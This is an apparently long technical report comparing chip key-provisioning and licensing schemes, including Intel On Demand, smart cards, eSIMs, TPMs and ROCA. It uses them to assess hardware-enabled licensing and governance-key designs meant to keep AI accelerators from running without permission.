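The licence format in Intel (2022) closely matches the general layout above. It contains a code that marks the licence as one-time or metered, a 64-bit licence number, the 64-bit PPIN and a code for each feature. The processor also stores a 384-bit hash of the equipment maker's public key. Because the key certificate is separate from the licence, the processor does not need to hold every seller's key when it leaves the factory. Whoever signs key certificates therefore decides who may sell activations, so an accelerator that copied this design would need to protect the certificate-signing key as closely as the governance key.

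Intel's layout has no nonce, but it has the licence number and a count of licences that only goes up. Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists one error for a key with the wrong PPIN and another for a licence that the processor already has, so the system rejects the same two misuses that chips B and A reject in the example. Lenovo also requires customers to install keys in the order they acquired them. It does not give the reason, but a counter would create that requirement.

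Intel limits how many failed and successful attempts a processor allows before it needs a power cycle. It also warns when the licence memory has used 50, 75 and 90 per cent of its permitted updates. That memory suited customers who bought a few features. An accelerator that stored a new licence every day would need memory that withstands many more writes.

Moving a licence is harder to secure than issuing one. When a processor fails, a Lenovo customer enters the old and new PPINs, selects the features to transfer and receives a key for the replacement. Reporting the processor's state afterwards is optional. If the old processor still worked and kept its licence, the customer might have two activated processors after paying to activate one. A seller might accept that loss, but a regulator that allowed such transfers could lose track of working accelerators. The regulator should require the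 old chip to sign a statement that it has deleted its licence, or require someone to inspect and destroy a chip that can no longer sign. Some On Demand processors can already sign a hash of their licence memory, which would be a starting point for such a statement.

Intel appears to have ended the programme. Maruccia reports in *Intel has abandoned its controversial "On Demand" processor technology* that Intel archived the project's public code repository on 10 November 2025 and removed many related web pages. HotHardware notes that Xeon 6 lacks the feature. According to TechRadar, Intel gave little public explanation, so the programme's end is inferred from these changes. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes customers' objections to paying for circuits already inside processors they had bought. These accounts suggest that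 the programme failed commercially, and they do not mention anyone breaking the lock.

### Feature activation with a PUF

A PUF can supply the chip-specific key for an activation message. Synopsys promotes this for what it calls a "Soft SKU", in which a chipmaker sells one design as several products with different features. Synopsys argues that software locks are vulnerable because someone who breaks one copy can repeat the attack everywhere. A PUF gives each chip its own key.

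In one design, the chip reconstructs its PUF key during provisioning, derives a separate activation key from it and sends the issuer an encrypted copy of the activation key. When a customer later buys a feature, the issuer uses the activation key to authenticate a message for that chip. The chip can keep the message in ordinary external memory and check it each time it starts. If someone copies the memory, including the PUF's helper data, to another chip, that chip cannot reconstruct the same key, so the check fails.

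A PUF does not record which messages the chip has used, so the chip still needs a protected nonce or counter. Without one, an owner could restore an earlier copy of the external memory, and the PUF would reconstruct the same key as before. This is harmless for a permanent feature but would let the owner reuse a 30-day activation.

Chipmakers can also activate features before sale. BlackBerry Certicom's *Manufacturing governance, brand protection, and new-feature enablement* advertises a system that turns features on during outsourced manufacture, so the maker can decide late in production which version of a chip to sell. If each activation message works on only one chip, a contractor that keeps copies cannot use them to activate surplus chips, but it could still steal the chips it had activated.

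## How smart cards, SIMs and trusted platform modules do the same job

For decades, makers of payment cards, SIM cards and PC security chips have used contractors to put secrets into their chips. Accelerator makers can borrow several of their methods and learn from their failures.

### Smart cards and master keys

A smart card is a plastic card with a security chip inside. A chip maker produces the blank chips, a card maker mounts them in plastic, and a personalisation bureau writes each card's keys and account details. The issuer is the bank or phone operator that orders the cards.

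The chip maker locks each blank chip with a transport key, a secret that the bureau needs before it can write to the chip. The key travels separately from the chips, so someone who steals a box of chips cannot personalise them. The bureau's equipment uses the transport key to log in, then replaces it with the issuer's keys, after which the chip maker's copy no longer works. "Transport key" can also mean a key that encrypts a file of card keys sent between firms.

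An issuer with ten million cards can derive all their keys from one master key, just as a licence issuer could for its chips:

card key = F(master key, card number)

F is a function such as HMAC, whose result does not reveal the master key. Each card stores only its own key. When someone uses a card, it sends its number, and the issuer's HSM recalculates the card's key from that number and the master key.

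Take a toy version in which the master key is 7. The issuer raises the card number to the power of 7, divides by 101 and uses the remainder as the card key:

| Card number | Card number to the power of 7 | Card key (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 27 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 66 |
| 5 | 78,125 | 52 |

Suppose a thief opens card 2 and extracts its key, 27. The numbers here are small enough that the thief could find the master key by trying every power. That search is infeasible with full-size keys and a sound choice of F, so cards 3 and 5 would stay safe.

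A thief who steals the master key can imitate any card without opening it. To imitate card 11, the thief calculates 11⁷ = 19,487,171 and takes the remainder, 29. This works even if the issuer has not made card 11 yet. At a million calculations a second, the thief could produce the keys for all ten million cards in ten seconds.

Issuers can limit the damage by using a different master key for each batch. If ten million cards were split evenly among 100 master keys, a bureau that leaked one key would expose 100,000 cards. The issuer can also derive the card keys itself so that the bureau doesn't need a master key, but then it has to send the bureau a file of secret keys.

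GlobalPlatform, an industry body, publishes protocols for sending keys and software to a card over a secure channel. The one called SCP03 uses symmetric keys:

1. The server sends the card a random challenge.
2. The card chooses a challenge of its own. From its stored keys and both challenges, it derives session keys, which are keys for this connection only. It returns its challenge, its identifying data and a MAC.
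3. The server recalculates the card's stored keys from the master key, derives the same session keys and checks the MAC.
4. The server sends back its own MAC, which the card checks before it accepts further commands.
5. The server sends the new keys, encrypted and authenticated with the session keys.

The bureau's card reader can relay these messages but can't read the new keys. However, both challenges cross the connection unencrypted, so anyone who records the session and knows the card's stored keys can derive the session keys and decrypt the new keys. Replacing a chip's stolen transport key over this channel therefore helps only if the thief doesn't record the exchange. OpenTitan's factory protocol and eSIMs avoid this problem by using temporary key pairs.

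### The intrusion at Gemalto

A SIM card contains a secret key, and the operator keeps a copy, as Global Voices' *Your Mobile Privacy Is Under Threat Because of US and UK Spies* (2015) explains. SIM makers have commonly generated these keys, written them to the cards and sent each operator a file with the keys for its order. Anyone who copies the file has the secret key of every card listed in it.

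On 19 February 2015, the news site The Intercept alleged that the British and US intelligence agencies GCHQ and NSA had hacked the SIM maker Gemalto to steal such keys. The report relied on documents from Edward Snowden and concerned attacks in 2010 and 2011, according to DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015). Statewatch's *The Great SIM Heist* quotes a passage alleging that the agencies read Gemalto employees' emails to find people with access to its core networks and key-generating systems. The digital rights group EFF quotes another, which explains that stolen keys would let the agencies listen to calls without leaving a trace on the operator's network, and decrypt calls they had recorded earlier.

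Gemalto (2015) reported six days after the allegations that the operation had probably happened, but that the attackers had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys. In June 2010 it had noticed someone trying to spy on the office network at a French site. In July 2010 someone had sent malware to one of its customers in emails that appeared to come from Gemalto. It had also detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers.

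Gemalto argued that the agencies had mainly intercepted key files on their way between suppliers and operators. According to the leaked documents, the technique produced no results against Pakistani networks, which were using Gemalto's secure transfer system at the time. The documents attributed only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges, about 2 per cent, to SIM suppliers. A Somali operator reportedly lost 300,000 keys, but Gemalto had never sold it any SIM cards.

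The evidence about transfers is stronger than Gemalto's assurance about its own networks. The evidence comes from the attackers' documents, which Gemalto assumed were genuine. Gemalto based its assurance on an investigation of itself that took less than a week and used records of only the attacks it had detected at the time.

Gemalto also claimed that stolen keys would expose only calls on 2G networks, which understates the risk. Phones on 3G and 4G networks also derive their session keys from the SIM's secret, so an eavesdropper who had that secret and the operator's algorithm settings could derive the same keys.

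A file of symmetric licence keys sent from an accelerator maker to a regulator would be the same kind of target. The maker could encrypt the file so that only the regulator's HSM could open it, which would keep the keys away from email accounts and office computers at both ends. But every other organisation that received the keys would have to protect them equally well. Signed licences avoid the problem because the maker has no secret keys to send.

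### How an eSIM profile reaches one chip

A phone with an eSIM downloads its subscription as a profile, which contains the operator's settings and secret keys. A security chip in the phone, called an eUICC, installs the profile. *SGP.22 v2.7* (2026), from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, specifies this process for consumer devices.

The eSIM chip starts with a private identity key, a certificate for the public half and a GSMA root public key for checking other parties' certificates. The phone's software then relays messages between the chip and the operator's download server:

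1. The chip generates a random challenge.
2. The server signs a message that contains this challenge, a challenge of its own, its address and a transaction number. The chip checks the signature and the server's certificate, and signs nothing until both are valid.
3. The chip signs the server's challenge and the transaction number. The server checks this signature and follows the chip's certificates back to a GSMA root.
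4. The server finds the customer's order. If the operator has already linked the order to a chip identifier, the server rejects any other chip.
5. Once the user agrees to the download, the chip generates a one-time key pair and signs the public half with its identity key.
6. The server checks the signature, links the order to this chip if it has not done so already, and generates its own one-time key pair.
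7. Each side combines its one-time private key with the other side's public key. Both arrive at the same session keys, which the server uses to encrypt the profile for the chip.
8. The chip decrypts and installs the profile, then signs a statement of the result.

The encrypted download is called a bound profile package. If someone copies it to another phone, that phone's chip cannot decrypt it because it lacks the one-time private key. The software on the original phone cannot read the package either, so it is in the same position as the tester in OpenTitan's factory protocol.

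The chip uses its identity key only to make signatures, not to calculate the session keys, so someone who records a download and later extracts the identity key still cannot decrypt the recording. This property is called forward secrecy, and SCP03 lacks it. Forward secrecy depends on the chip deleting its one-time private key. GSMA lets a chip store that key and reuse it after an interrupted download, so the recording is at risk until the chip deletes the key.

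The server can prepare profiles in bulk and encrypt each one in advance with different random keys. When a chip requests a profile, the server encrypts only that profile's random keys with the chip's session keys, so it doesn't have to encrypt the whole profile again. An accelerator maker could deliver a large confidential firmware file this way by encrypting it once and sending each chip a small package containing the file's key.

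The signed result in step 8 would also be useful in an accelerator. The eSIM chip keeps this result until the phone has delivered it to the server, unless the chip runs out of storage. If an accelerator kept a signed result for each activation message, an issuer could check whether a message had worked before sending a replacement.

### What one broken eSIM chip exposed

In 2025 a research lab extracted the private identity key from an eSIM chip that ran software from the company Kigen. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes how the lab used known installation keys to load a malicious application, which exploited flaws in the chip's Java software. A program on an ordinary computer could then use the extracted key to impersonate the chip. Download servers sent profiles for several operators, including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile, to the program, which decrypted them.

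The researchers used only profiles they had bought. They should not be able to obtain a profile that a server has already linked to someone else's chip. But they installed one Orange profile on two cards and put each card in a different phone. When they turned on the second phone, it received the calls and text messages instead of the first.

Kigen told The Hacker News (*eSIM Vulnerability*, 2025) that the problem was limited to a variant of its software for development and compliance testing. Kigen's *Security Bulletin KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) attributes it to test profiles with publicly known keys and states that most eSIM chips are not vulnerable. Security Explorations disagrees, arguing that the Java flaws could affect all of Kigen's eSIM products if an attacker obtained installation keys another way. The lab found the same flaws in a card with a different version of the software, which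 supports its argument.

In a reply included in Security Explorations' *GSMA eSA eUICC inquiry*, GSMA said it had made the installation keys in its test profile confidential and different for each profile. This blocks the method the lab used to get in, but the Java flaws need a separate patch. Kigen said it had distributed one, but the lab could not check it because Kigen would not give the patch to anyone without a customer agreement.

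The download protocol worked as designed. The servers encrypted each profile for the holder of a certified key, which in this case was a computer. They also appeared not to detect that one chip identity was collecting profiles from operators in many countries. A licence issuer should check for similar patterns, such as one accelerator requesting licences from two data centres.

An accelerator's stolen identity key would be less useful to a thief than a stolen SIM profile. A SIM profile is only data, so a copy gives the thief the complete service. An accelerator's key would let the thief sign false attestations or receive secrets meant for that chip, but it would not provide the chip's computing power.

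Removing a compromised eSIM chip from the system is difficult. GSMA does not revoke the certificates of individual chips, because there are so many and because it thinks a single chip is unlikely to be compromised. The 2025 attack undermines the second reason. GSMA can instead revoke the manufacturer's certificate for a whole model or production batch, but that would cut off every honest customer who uses one of those chips. There are far fewer AI accelerators, so a maker could feasibly keep a revocation record for each one.

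### Endorsement keys and credential activation

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip, or an equivalent protected part of a processor, that holds keys for a PC or server and can attest to the software that machine started. Its identity key is the endorsement key (EK), and the TPM's maker normally signs a certificate for the public half of that key. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK Credential Profile For TPM Family 2.0* (2022) defines the key and its certificate.

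Every TPM built to the 2.0 standard must have an endorsement key (EK) that can only decrypt, according to *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only*. The TPM proves that it holds this EK by decrypting a challenge. It signs attestations with a separate attestation key (AK), and the owner can create a different AK for each service so that the services cannot recognise the machine by a shared key.

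The EK certificate does not cover the AK, however. Before a registrar certifies an AK, it needs proof that the AK is in the same TPM as the EK. Two commands, MakeCredential and ActivateCredential, provide that proof. (Despite its name, ActivateCredential does not switch on a chip.)

1. The TPM creates an AK. The computer sends the registrar the EK certificate and the AK's public description, which includes its public key.
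2. The registrar checks the certificate. It also checks that the description marks the AK as a key that cannot leave its TPM. It then hashes the description to get the AK's name, *N*.
3. The registrar chooses a random secret *c* and runs MakeCredential, which generates a random seed *s*. MakeCredential encrypts *c* with a key derived from *s* and *N*, adds a MAC that covers *N*, and encrypts *s* with the EK's public key.
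4. The computer passes the result to the TPM in an ActivateCredential command that specifies the EK and the AK.
5. The TPM decrypts *s* with the EK and recalculates the MAC, using the name of the AK it has loaded. If the MAC matches, it decrypts *c* and gives it to the computer.
6. The computer returns *c*. The registrar compares it with the original and, if they match, certifies the AK.

The calculation in step 3 is:

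encryption key = KDF(*s*, "STORAGE", *N*)

MAC key = KDF(*s*, "INTEGRITY")

encrypted secret *x* = Encrypt(encryption key, *c*)

tag = MAC(MAC key, *x* ‖ *N*)

KDF is a key-derivation function, and the quoted words are fixed labels that keep the two derived keys different. The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) has an entry on an ActivateCredential label, which is relevant to anyone writing compatible software.

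Suppose an attacker with a genuine TPM wants a certificate for a signing key on a laptop, and sends the registrar the TPM's real EK certificate with a description of the laptop's key. The registrar's reply then contains the name of the laptop's key. If the attacker specifies a real AK in step 4, its name differs from the one in the reply, so the MAC does not match. The attacker also cannot load the laptop's private key into the TPM, because a TPM rejects a private key from outside if the key's description says it cannot leave its TPM.

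Arch Linux's manual page *tpm2_makecredential(1)* describes the result as a guarantee that the AK is on the same TPM as the EK. The companion page, manpath.be's *tpm2_activatecredential(1)*, describes a similar assurance for the registrar. The guarantee holds only if the registrar does both checks in step 2 and nobody has extracted the EK. Anyone who had extracted the EK could decrypt *s* on a laptop and skip the TPM's checks.

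The registrar can also set conditions, such as requiring the computer to have started approved software. The AK's name covers its authorisation policy, and *TPM2_ActivateCredential()* explains that the TPM enforces the sender's chosen policy before it releases the secret.

Code in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014) limits the secret to the length of a hash, which is 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. To send something larger, such as the AK's new certificate, the registrar can encrypt it with *c* as the key. The computer can then read the certificate only if activation succeeds.

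If an accelerator's identity key can sign, it is simpler to use it to sign the public half of any new key the accelerator creates. Credential activation is worth the extra steps if the identity key can only decrypt, or if the owner wants to prevent different customers from linking their attestation keys to the same chip. A regulator counting chips would want to be able to link those keys.

### ROCA and the quality of self-generated keys

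A maker's certificate does not show that a key is strong. In October 2017, researchers from Masaryk University and their colleagues disclosed a flaw called ROCA in keys that many Infineon security chips had generated. The keys were for RSA, a public-key method in which the private key depends on two secret prime numbers and the public key contains their product. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product.

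Infineon's software used a shortcut that produced primes with a recognisable structure. For several common key lengths, this narrowed the search so much that an attacker with enough computing power could calculate the private key from the public key, without access to the chip.

The flaw affected both smart cards and TPMs. Estonia had issued about 750,000 national identity cards with vulnerable keys. It suspended their certificates in November 2017, and cardholders had to renew them online or at a government office. Several large PC makers released firmware updates for their TPMs. An update could correct how a TPM made new keys, but owners still had to replace the weak keys it had already made.

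The chips affected by ROCA generated their private keys internally and kept them there, but the keys were weak, so an attacker needed neither a dishonest factory nor a stolen file. A check for duplicate public keys would not have detected the weakness. The researchers' test could recognise a vulnerable key from its public half, but only because they already knew what structure to look for. An accelerator maker should therefore have independent cryptographers examine the key-generation code before production, and test public keys for known weaknesses as the chips leave the factory.

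An accelerator that uses elliptic-curve keys, as OpenTitan does, would avoid this flaw. An elliptic-curve private key is essentially a random number, so the chip doesn't need a shortcut for finding primes, though it still needs a good random number generator.

Replacing a weak identity key is harder than replacing other keys, because the chip normally uses the identity key to prove that a new key belongs to it. Attackers who can calculate the old private key can use it to sign a public key of their own, and the maker cannot distinguish that key from one the chip generated. Estonia could check people's identities in person instead. An accelerator maker would need a second, unaffected key on the chip or a physical inspection of the chip. Caliptra chips can have two identity keys for different signature methods, which would help if only one method had a flaw, but not if attackers could guess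 the secret from which both keys are derived.

### What carries over to AI accelerators

| | Payment cards and SIM cards | eSIM chips | TPMs | AI accelerators that need permission to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the device? | Usually the issuer, though the customer carries it | The phone's owner | The computer's owner | The data-centre operator or its customer |
| Who benefits from defeating it? | Fraudsters and eavesdroppers | Eavesdroppers and people who hijack phone numbers | Data thieves, malware writers and owners who want to fake an attestation | Smugglers and the owner |
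| What is one success worth? | One account or subscription | One subscription, or the operator's secrets in a profile | One computer's data or identity | Years of computing on an expensive chip |
| Is there established certification? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for checking permission to run |
| How does it get new keys? | The issuer usually sends a new card | The operator sends a new profile, but the chip's identity key stays | The TPM makes new keys, sometimes after a firmware update | The issuer sends new licences, but an identity key based on fuses is hard to replace |
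| May the holder opt out? | Yes, by giving up the service | Usually, by deleting the profile | Usually, by turning the TPM off | No, or the restriction would have no effect |

A transport lock with a different key for each chip would suit accelerators if the receiving site replaces the key over a connection with forward secrecy. Accelerators could also adopt GSMA's signed receipts and its method of encrypting a secret for one authenticated chip. Makers should sign licences instead of using master-key derivation for them.

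Certification is worth copying, but it does not rule out vulnerabilities. GSMA certifies many eSIM products each year, including chips and servers, according to its *eSIM Compliance Report 2025* (2025). For TPMs, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2021) gives laboratories a common set of security requirements to test against. Yet Kigen's software ran on a certified chip, and ROCA affected certified products. Evaluators would also need to test accelerators against a stronger attacker, an owner who can afford to destroy several chips while looking for a weakness.

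Certification also has to cover the factories. In July 2025, Security Explorations counted 74 accredited sites that could create eSIM chip identities and 44 that could supply profiles. An accelerator maker could use far fewer sites, so an insider would have fewer places to issue a false identity.

The eSIM rules on opting out are designed for a cooperative user. An operator can set a rule in a profile that forbids the user to disable or delete that profile, for example while the customer is under contract. GSMA allows this only if a table in the chip permits it for that operator, and the table can also require the user's consent. The chip relies on the phone's software to ask for consent and cannot check that it did. An accelerator could not rely on the server's software this way, because the owner controls the server and may want to avoid the restriction.

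Cards and SIMs have a second defence that accelerators lack. A bank can decline a payment from a cloned card, and an operator can block a stolen SIM, because both are useful only when they connect to the issuer's system. An accelerator can train a model without contacting anyone outside the data centre. If its owner defeats the check inside the chip, the chip will keep computing even if the issuer refuses to renew the licence.

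## Adding a governance key that controls whether an AI chip may run

A limit on an accelerator's use works only if the chip itself enforces it. In most proposals, the chip does this by checking licences with the public half of the governance key. Designers have proposed putting this check in the accelerator's existing firmware, in thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, or in a separate processor that controls the accelerator's connections.

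### What current accelerators already hold

Several of these proposals use NVIDIA's H100 as their example. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100, which lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. With secure boot, a security device checks that the firmware is authentic before the chip can start. Rollback protection rejects old firmware, even if the maker signed it, by comparing its version number with a stored minimum that can only rise. Key revocation lets the maker withdraw a firmware-signing key.

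Besides the identity key in its fuses, the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power consumption, according to a RAND report that Ansari summarises. Ansari considers these counters weak protection against a determined owner, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

A licensing scheme could reuse each of these features:

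| Feature | Use in licensing |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | Stops the owner from loading firmware without the licence check |
| Rollback protection | Stops the owner from going back to firmware that predates the check |
| Device identity key | Proves to the issuer which chip is asking and which firmware it runs |
| Performance counters | Measure how much of a licence the chip has used |

The chip would still need the governance public key and code that uses it to check licences. It may already have a processor suitable for running that code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each NVIDIA accelerator contains 10 to 40 small processor cores. Some of these cores form a control processor with access to everything on the chip, including its memory controllers.

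### Licensing through a firmware update

Petrie's 2024 design adds a licence check to the firmware, so it could work on chips that customers already own. Each licence names one chip and contains a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, which are ticks of the chip's internal clock. A regulator signs the licence with the governance key. The chip then follows these steps:

1. Secure boot verifies the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key.
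2. The firmware searches the chip's local memory for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip identifier, a sensible allowance and a number higher than any it has used before.
3. If there is no such licence, the firmware reports an error and the chip refuses to compute.
4. If there is one, the firmware permanently records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

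Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and a chip with several clocks can compare them to detect tampering. Clock cycles measure how long the chip runs, not how much useful work it does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists alternatives such as arithmetic operations, memory transfers and energy, and suggests metering several quantities at once to make tampering harder.

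The permanent record in step 4 limits how many licences a chip can ever use. Fuses are a safe place for it, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Each licence has to set at least one more fuse, so 100 fuses can record at most 100 licences. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz, this gives:

10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

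Five years of continuous use would take about 268 licences, and 100 fuses would run out in less than two years. Restarts make the shortage worse, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off:

| Cycles per licence | Running time | Licences in five years without restarts | Licences in five years with a restart every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^15 | 6.8 days | 268 | 300 |
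| 2.7 × 10^15 | 18 days | 99 | 120 |
| 4.6 × 10^15 | 31 days | 58 | 60 |

Licences of 31 days would fit within 100 fuses, but a stolen chip could run for a month on a single licence. If the chip instead requested a licence with a fresh nonce at every start, it would not need to record old licences.

An exploitable bug in any signed firmware release could also undo the scheme, because a chip can run that release indefinitely if its stored minimum version is no higher than the release's. Petrie and Aarne describe another attack, in which an owner with physical access loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the firmware.

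Even if the chip withstands these attacks, whoever holds the maker's firmware-signing key can remove the licence check or replace the governance public key. A regulator who adopts this design has to trust the chip maker, its employees and its key storage.

Owners of chips already in use would have to install the update themselves. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases. The chip would then attest that its minimum firmware version had risen, because otherwise an owner could install the update and later remove it. Neither incentive would persuade someone who had bought smuggled chips, so the update would mainly affect new chips and those with cooperative owners.

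The design is attractive because it could be implemented quickly. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could support licensing within a year.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A check in firmware gives an attacker one target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into the accelerator's circuits. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data:

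1. At power-on, the block's allowance is zero and its function is off.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip sends it to the licence issuer.
3. The issuer signs the nonce with the governance key. The result is a licence for that block.
4. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuitry, then increases its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits, and turns the function off again at zero.

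For example, a routing block might send data left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. If a few such blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong. An attacker therefore has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits around them. A voltage glitch would have to succeed in thousands of places. Rewiring the blocks with a focused ion beam, a tool for editing finished circuits, would be difficult because the features on an advanced chip are smaller than most such tools can resolve.

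The signature checker makes up most of each block and takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. He assumes the blocks would take up the same share of the chip's area. The estimate leaves out the circuitry that carries nonces and licences to and from the blocks, and he acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout.

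The design relies on nonces not repeating, because an old licence would work again if a block drew the same nonce. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years:

10^6 × 10^3 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12 licences

He gives the total as 36 × 10^12, which would fit 10,000 blocks per chip instead of 1,000. His conclusion still holds with the corrected total of 3.65 × 10^12, since the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10^−26. If each of the one billion blocks drew 1,000 nonces a second, the first match would take about three million years on average. These figures assume a sound random number generator, which is hard to verify in a chip from an untrusted foundry.

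Having so many blocks also multiplies the number of signatures the issuer must produce. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators with 1,000 blocks each would need ten million signatures. At 1,000 signatures a second, that would take 2.8 hours, or 28 hours if each accelerator had 10,000 blocks. The issuer could buy faster equipment or sign one hash that covers many nonces, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that the hash covered its own nonce.

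A more serious gap is that a random nonce does not identify the chip it came from. A smuggler could send a smuggled chip's nonces to an accomplice at an approved data centre, who would submit them as if they came from an approved chip. To prevent this, the chip's root of trust could sign its list of nonces with the device identity key. But the identity key would then be a single target again, since anyone who extracts it from an approved chip can sign a smuggled chip's nonces. The issuer can limit the loss by granting each registered chip no more running time than one chip can use, so that a smuggled chip could run only on time taken from an approved one.

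A dishonest foundry could try to leave a way around the blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. The audit would also have to confirm that every route for data passes through several blocks. Otherwise, an owner might write programs that use only the unguarded routes. Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip and that no single tamper-proof boundary encloses them.

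Having more blocks also increases the risk of locking out an honest owner. If one block in a million had a fault that kept it permanently locked, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one such block. The maker would need to find these faults during testing or design the chip to work around a few of them.

### Where to keep the governance public key

Petrie's firmware design keeps the public key in the firmware, while his security blocks keep it in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the circuit layout. A designer could also use fuses or antifuses. The more places an attacker could replace the key, the easier it usually is for the issuer to replace it too:

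| Location | Who could substitute another key | How the issuer could replace the key | Factory work for each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | Someone who alters the layout or masks, or an owner who edits the finished circuit | With new masks, which affect only new chips | None |
| Fuses or antifuses | A tester, until someone locks them | By writing to spare fuses, if the designer included any | Write the key or its hash, lock it and check it |
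| Firmware | Anyone with the maker's firmware-signing key | With a signed update | Load the firmware and raise the minimum version |

Petrie prefers mask ROM for the blocks because nobody can write the wrong key after fabrication, whether by accident or on purpose, which is useful when the test house is untrusted. But anyone who steals the private key can unlock every chip with the matching public key until those chips wear out. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch to limit the damage, but with mask ROM every batch would need at least one different mask.

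Fuses make it easy to give each batch of chips its own key, and the next company in the supply chain can check the stored hash in case a dishonest tester wrote a false key. A key stored in firmware is the easiest to replace but the least protected. O'Gara and colleagues call for storing the issuer's public key in memory that can't be modified, which would rule out firmware.

A designer could also combine these approaches. Mask ROM would hold a root public key, and the issuer would use the matching private key only to certify working licence keys. If a thief stole a working key, the issuer could certify a new one with a higher version number, and the chip would record that number in fuses and reject the old key. Theft of the root private key would still be a disaster, but the issuer would rarely need that key and so could keep it offline. This requires an extra signature check and, in Petrie's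 design, a way to send the new version number to every block.

### What each kind of block needs from the factory

Petrie's main block needs no individual key or identifier from the factory. He recommends adding some blocks of other kinds, so that a flaw in one method would not unlock the whole chip. These alternatives put more demands on the factory.

A block without a random number generator can build each nonce from a permanent block identifier and a count of the licences it has used. With one antifuse per licence, daily renewal for five years needs about 2,000 antifuses in each block. Writing to them requires a high-voltage supply from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable it. The block should therefore confirm that the count has changed before it grants any running time.

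Another kind of block uses a symmetric key, in case quantum computers break the common signature methods. The factory writes a different 256-bit key into each block, and the issuer uses its copy to authenticate licences with the AES-256 cipher. Petrie cites an AES circuit of 20 square micrometres in an older 40-nanometre process, but that area would hold only about 30 simple gates, far fewer than AES needs. His claim that tens of thousands of these blocks would fit in 1 per cent of the chip therefore needs recalculating.

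The simplest kind uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret random bits, and the issuer has a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence is the list of their values. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded every licence would know about half the bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25. With a one-second delay between guesses, trying all 2^25 possibilities would take about a year.

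That estimate assumes the attacker works on one nonce at a time. If restarting the block produces a new nonce, the attacker can guess once per nonce and wait for a request made up mostly of known bits. Each attempt then has about a (3/4)^50 chance of success, or one in 1.8 million. If generating a nonce and checking a guess each take one second, the attack would take about 41 days on average. In practice, random requests would overlap, so 100 licences would reveal only about 3,900 bits, and the same attack would take about four years. A designer could easily make the attack harder by requesting more bits each time from a larger store.

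The amounts of data below assume 1,000 blocks of the same kind per chip:

| Type of block | What the factory writes into each chip | Licensing secrets the issuer holds for a million chips | What an insider could do with a copy of the factory's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and random nonce | Nothing, if the public key is in mask ROM | One private key | Nothing |
| Signature and counter | 1,000 block identifiers | One private key | Nothing |
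| Symmetric key | 32 kilobytes of keys | 32 gigabytes of keys | Make licences for these blocks |
| Stored random bits | 1.25 megabytes of secrets | 1.25 terabytes of secrets | Make licences for these blocks |

Petrie assumes that a trusted facility writes the stored bits, but an accelerator maker that relies on contractors may not have one. The chip's root of trust could instead generate the secrets and send the issuer an encrypted copy, but a weakness in that one circuit would then affect every block it served. Blocks that use secrets are safer as an addition to signature blocks than as a replacement, because an insider who copies the secrets still cannot unlock a chip that needs both kinds to run.

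### A separate processor that guards the accelerator

A licence check determines only whether a chip may run. Some proposals would also have the chip enforce rules about what it runs, such as a maximum size for a training run. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG, in which a small secure processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. Later work, including *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls the secure processor the "guarantee processor".

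All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that it can read, so it can block them. It also controls the keys that encrypt traffic between accelerators, and can withhold them to keep a chip out of a cluster without shutting it down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's traffic would take computing work equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's capacity for its PCIe link to the server, 3 per cent for its NVLink connections to other accelerators and 11 per cent for its main memory. Placing the guarantee processor further from the chip therefore requires less computing work, but lets it monitor less of the chip's activity.

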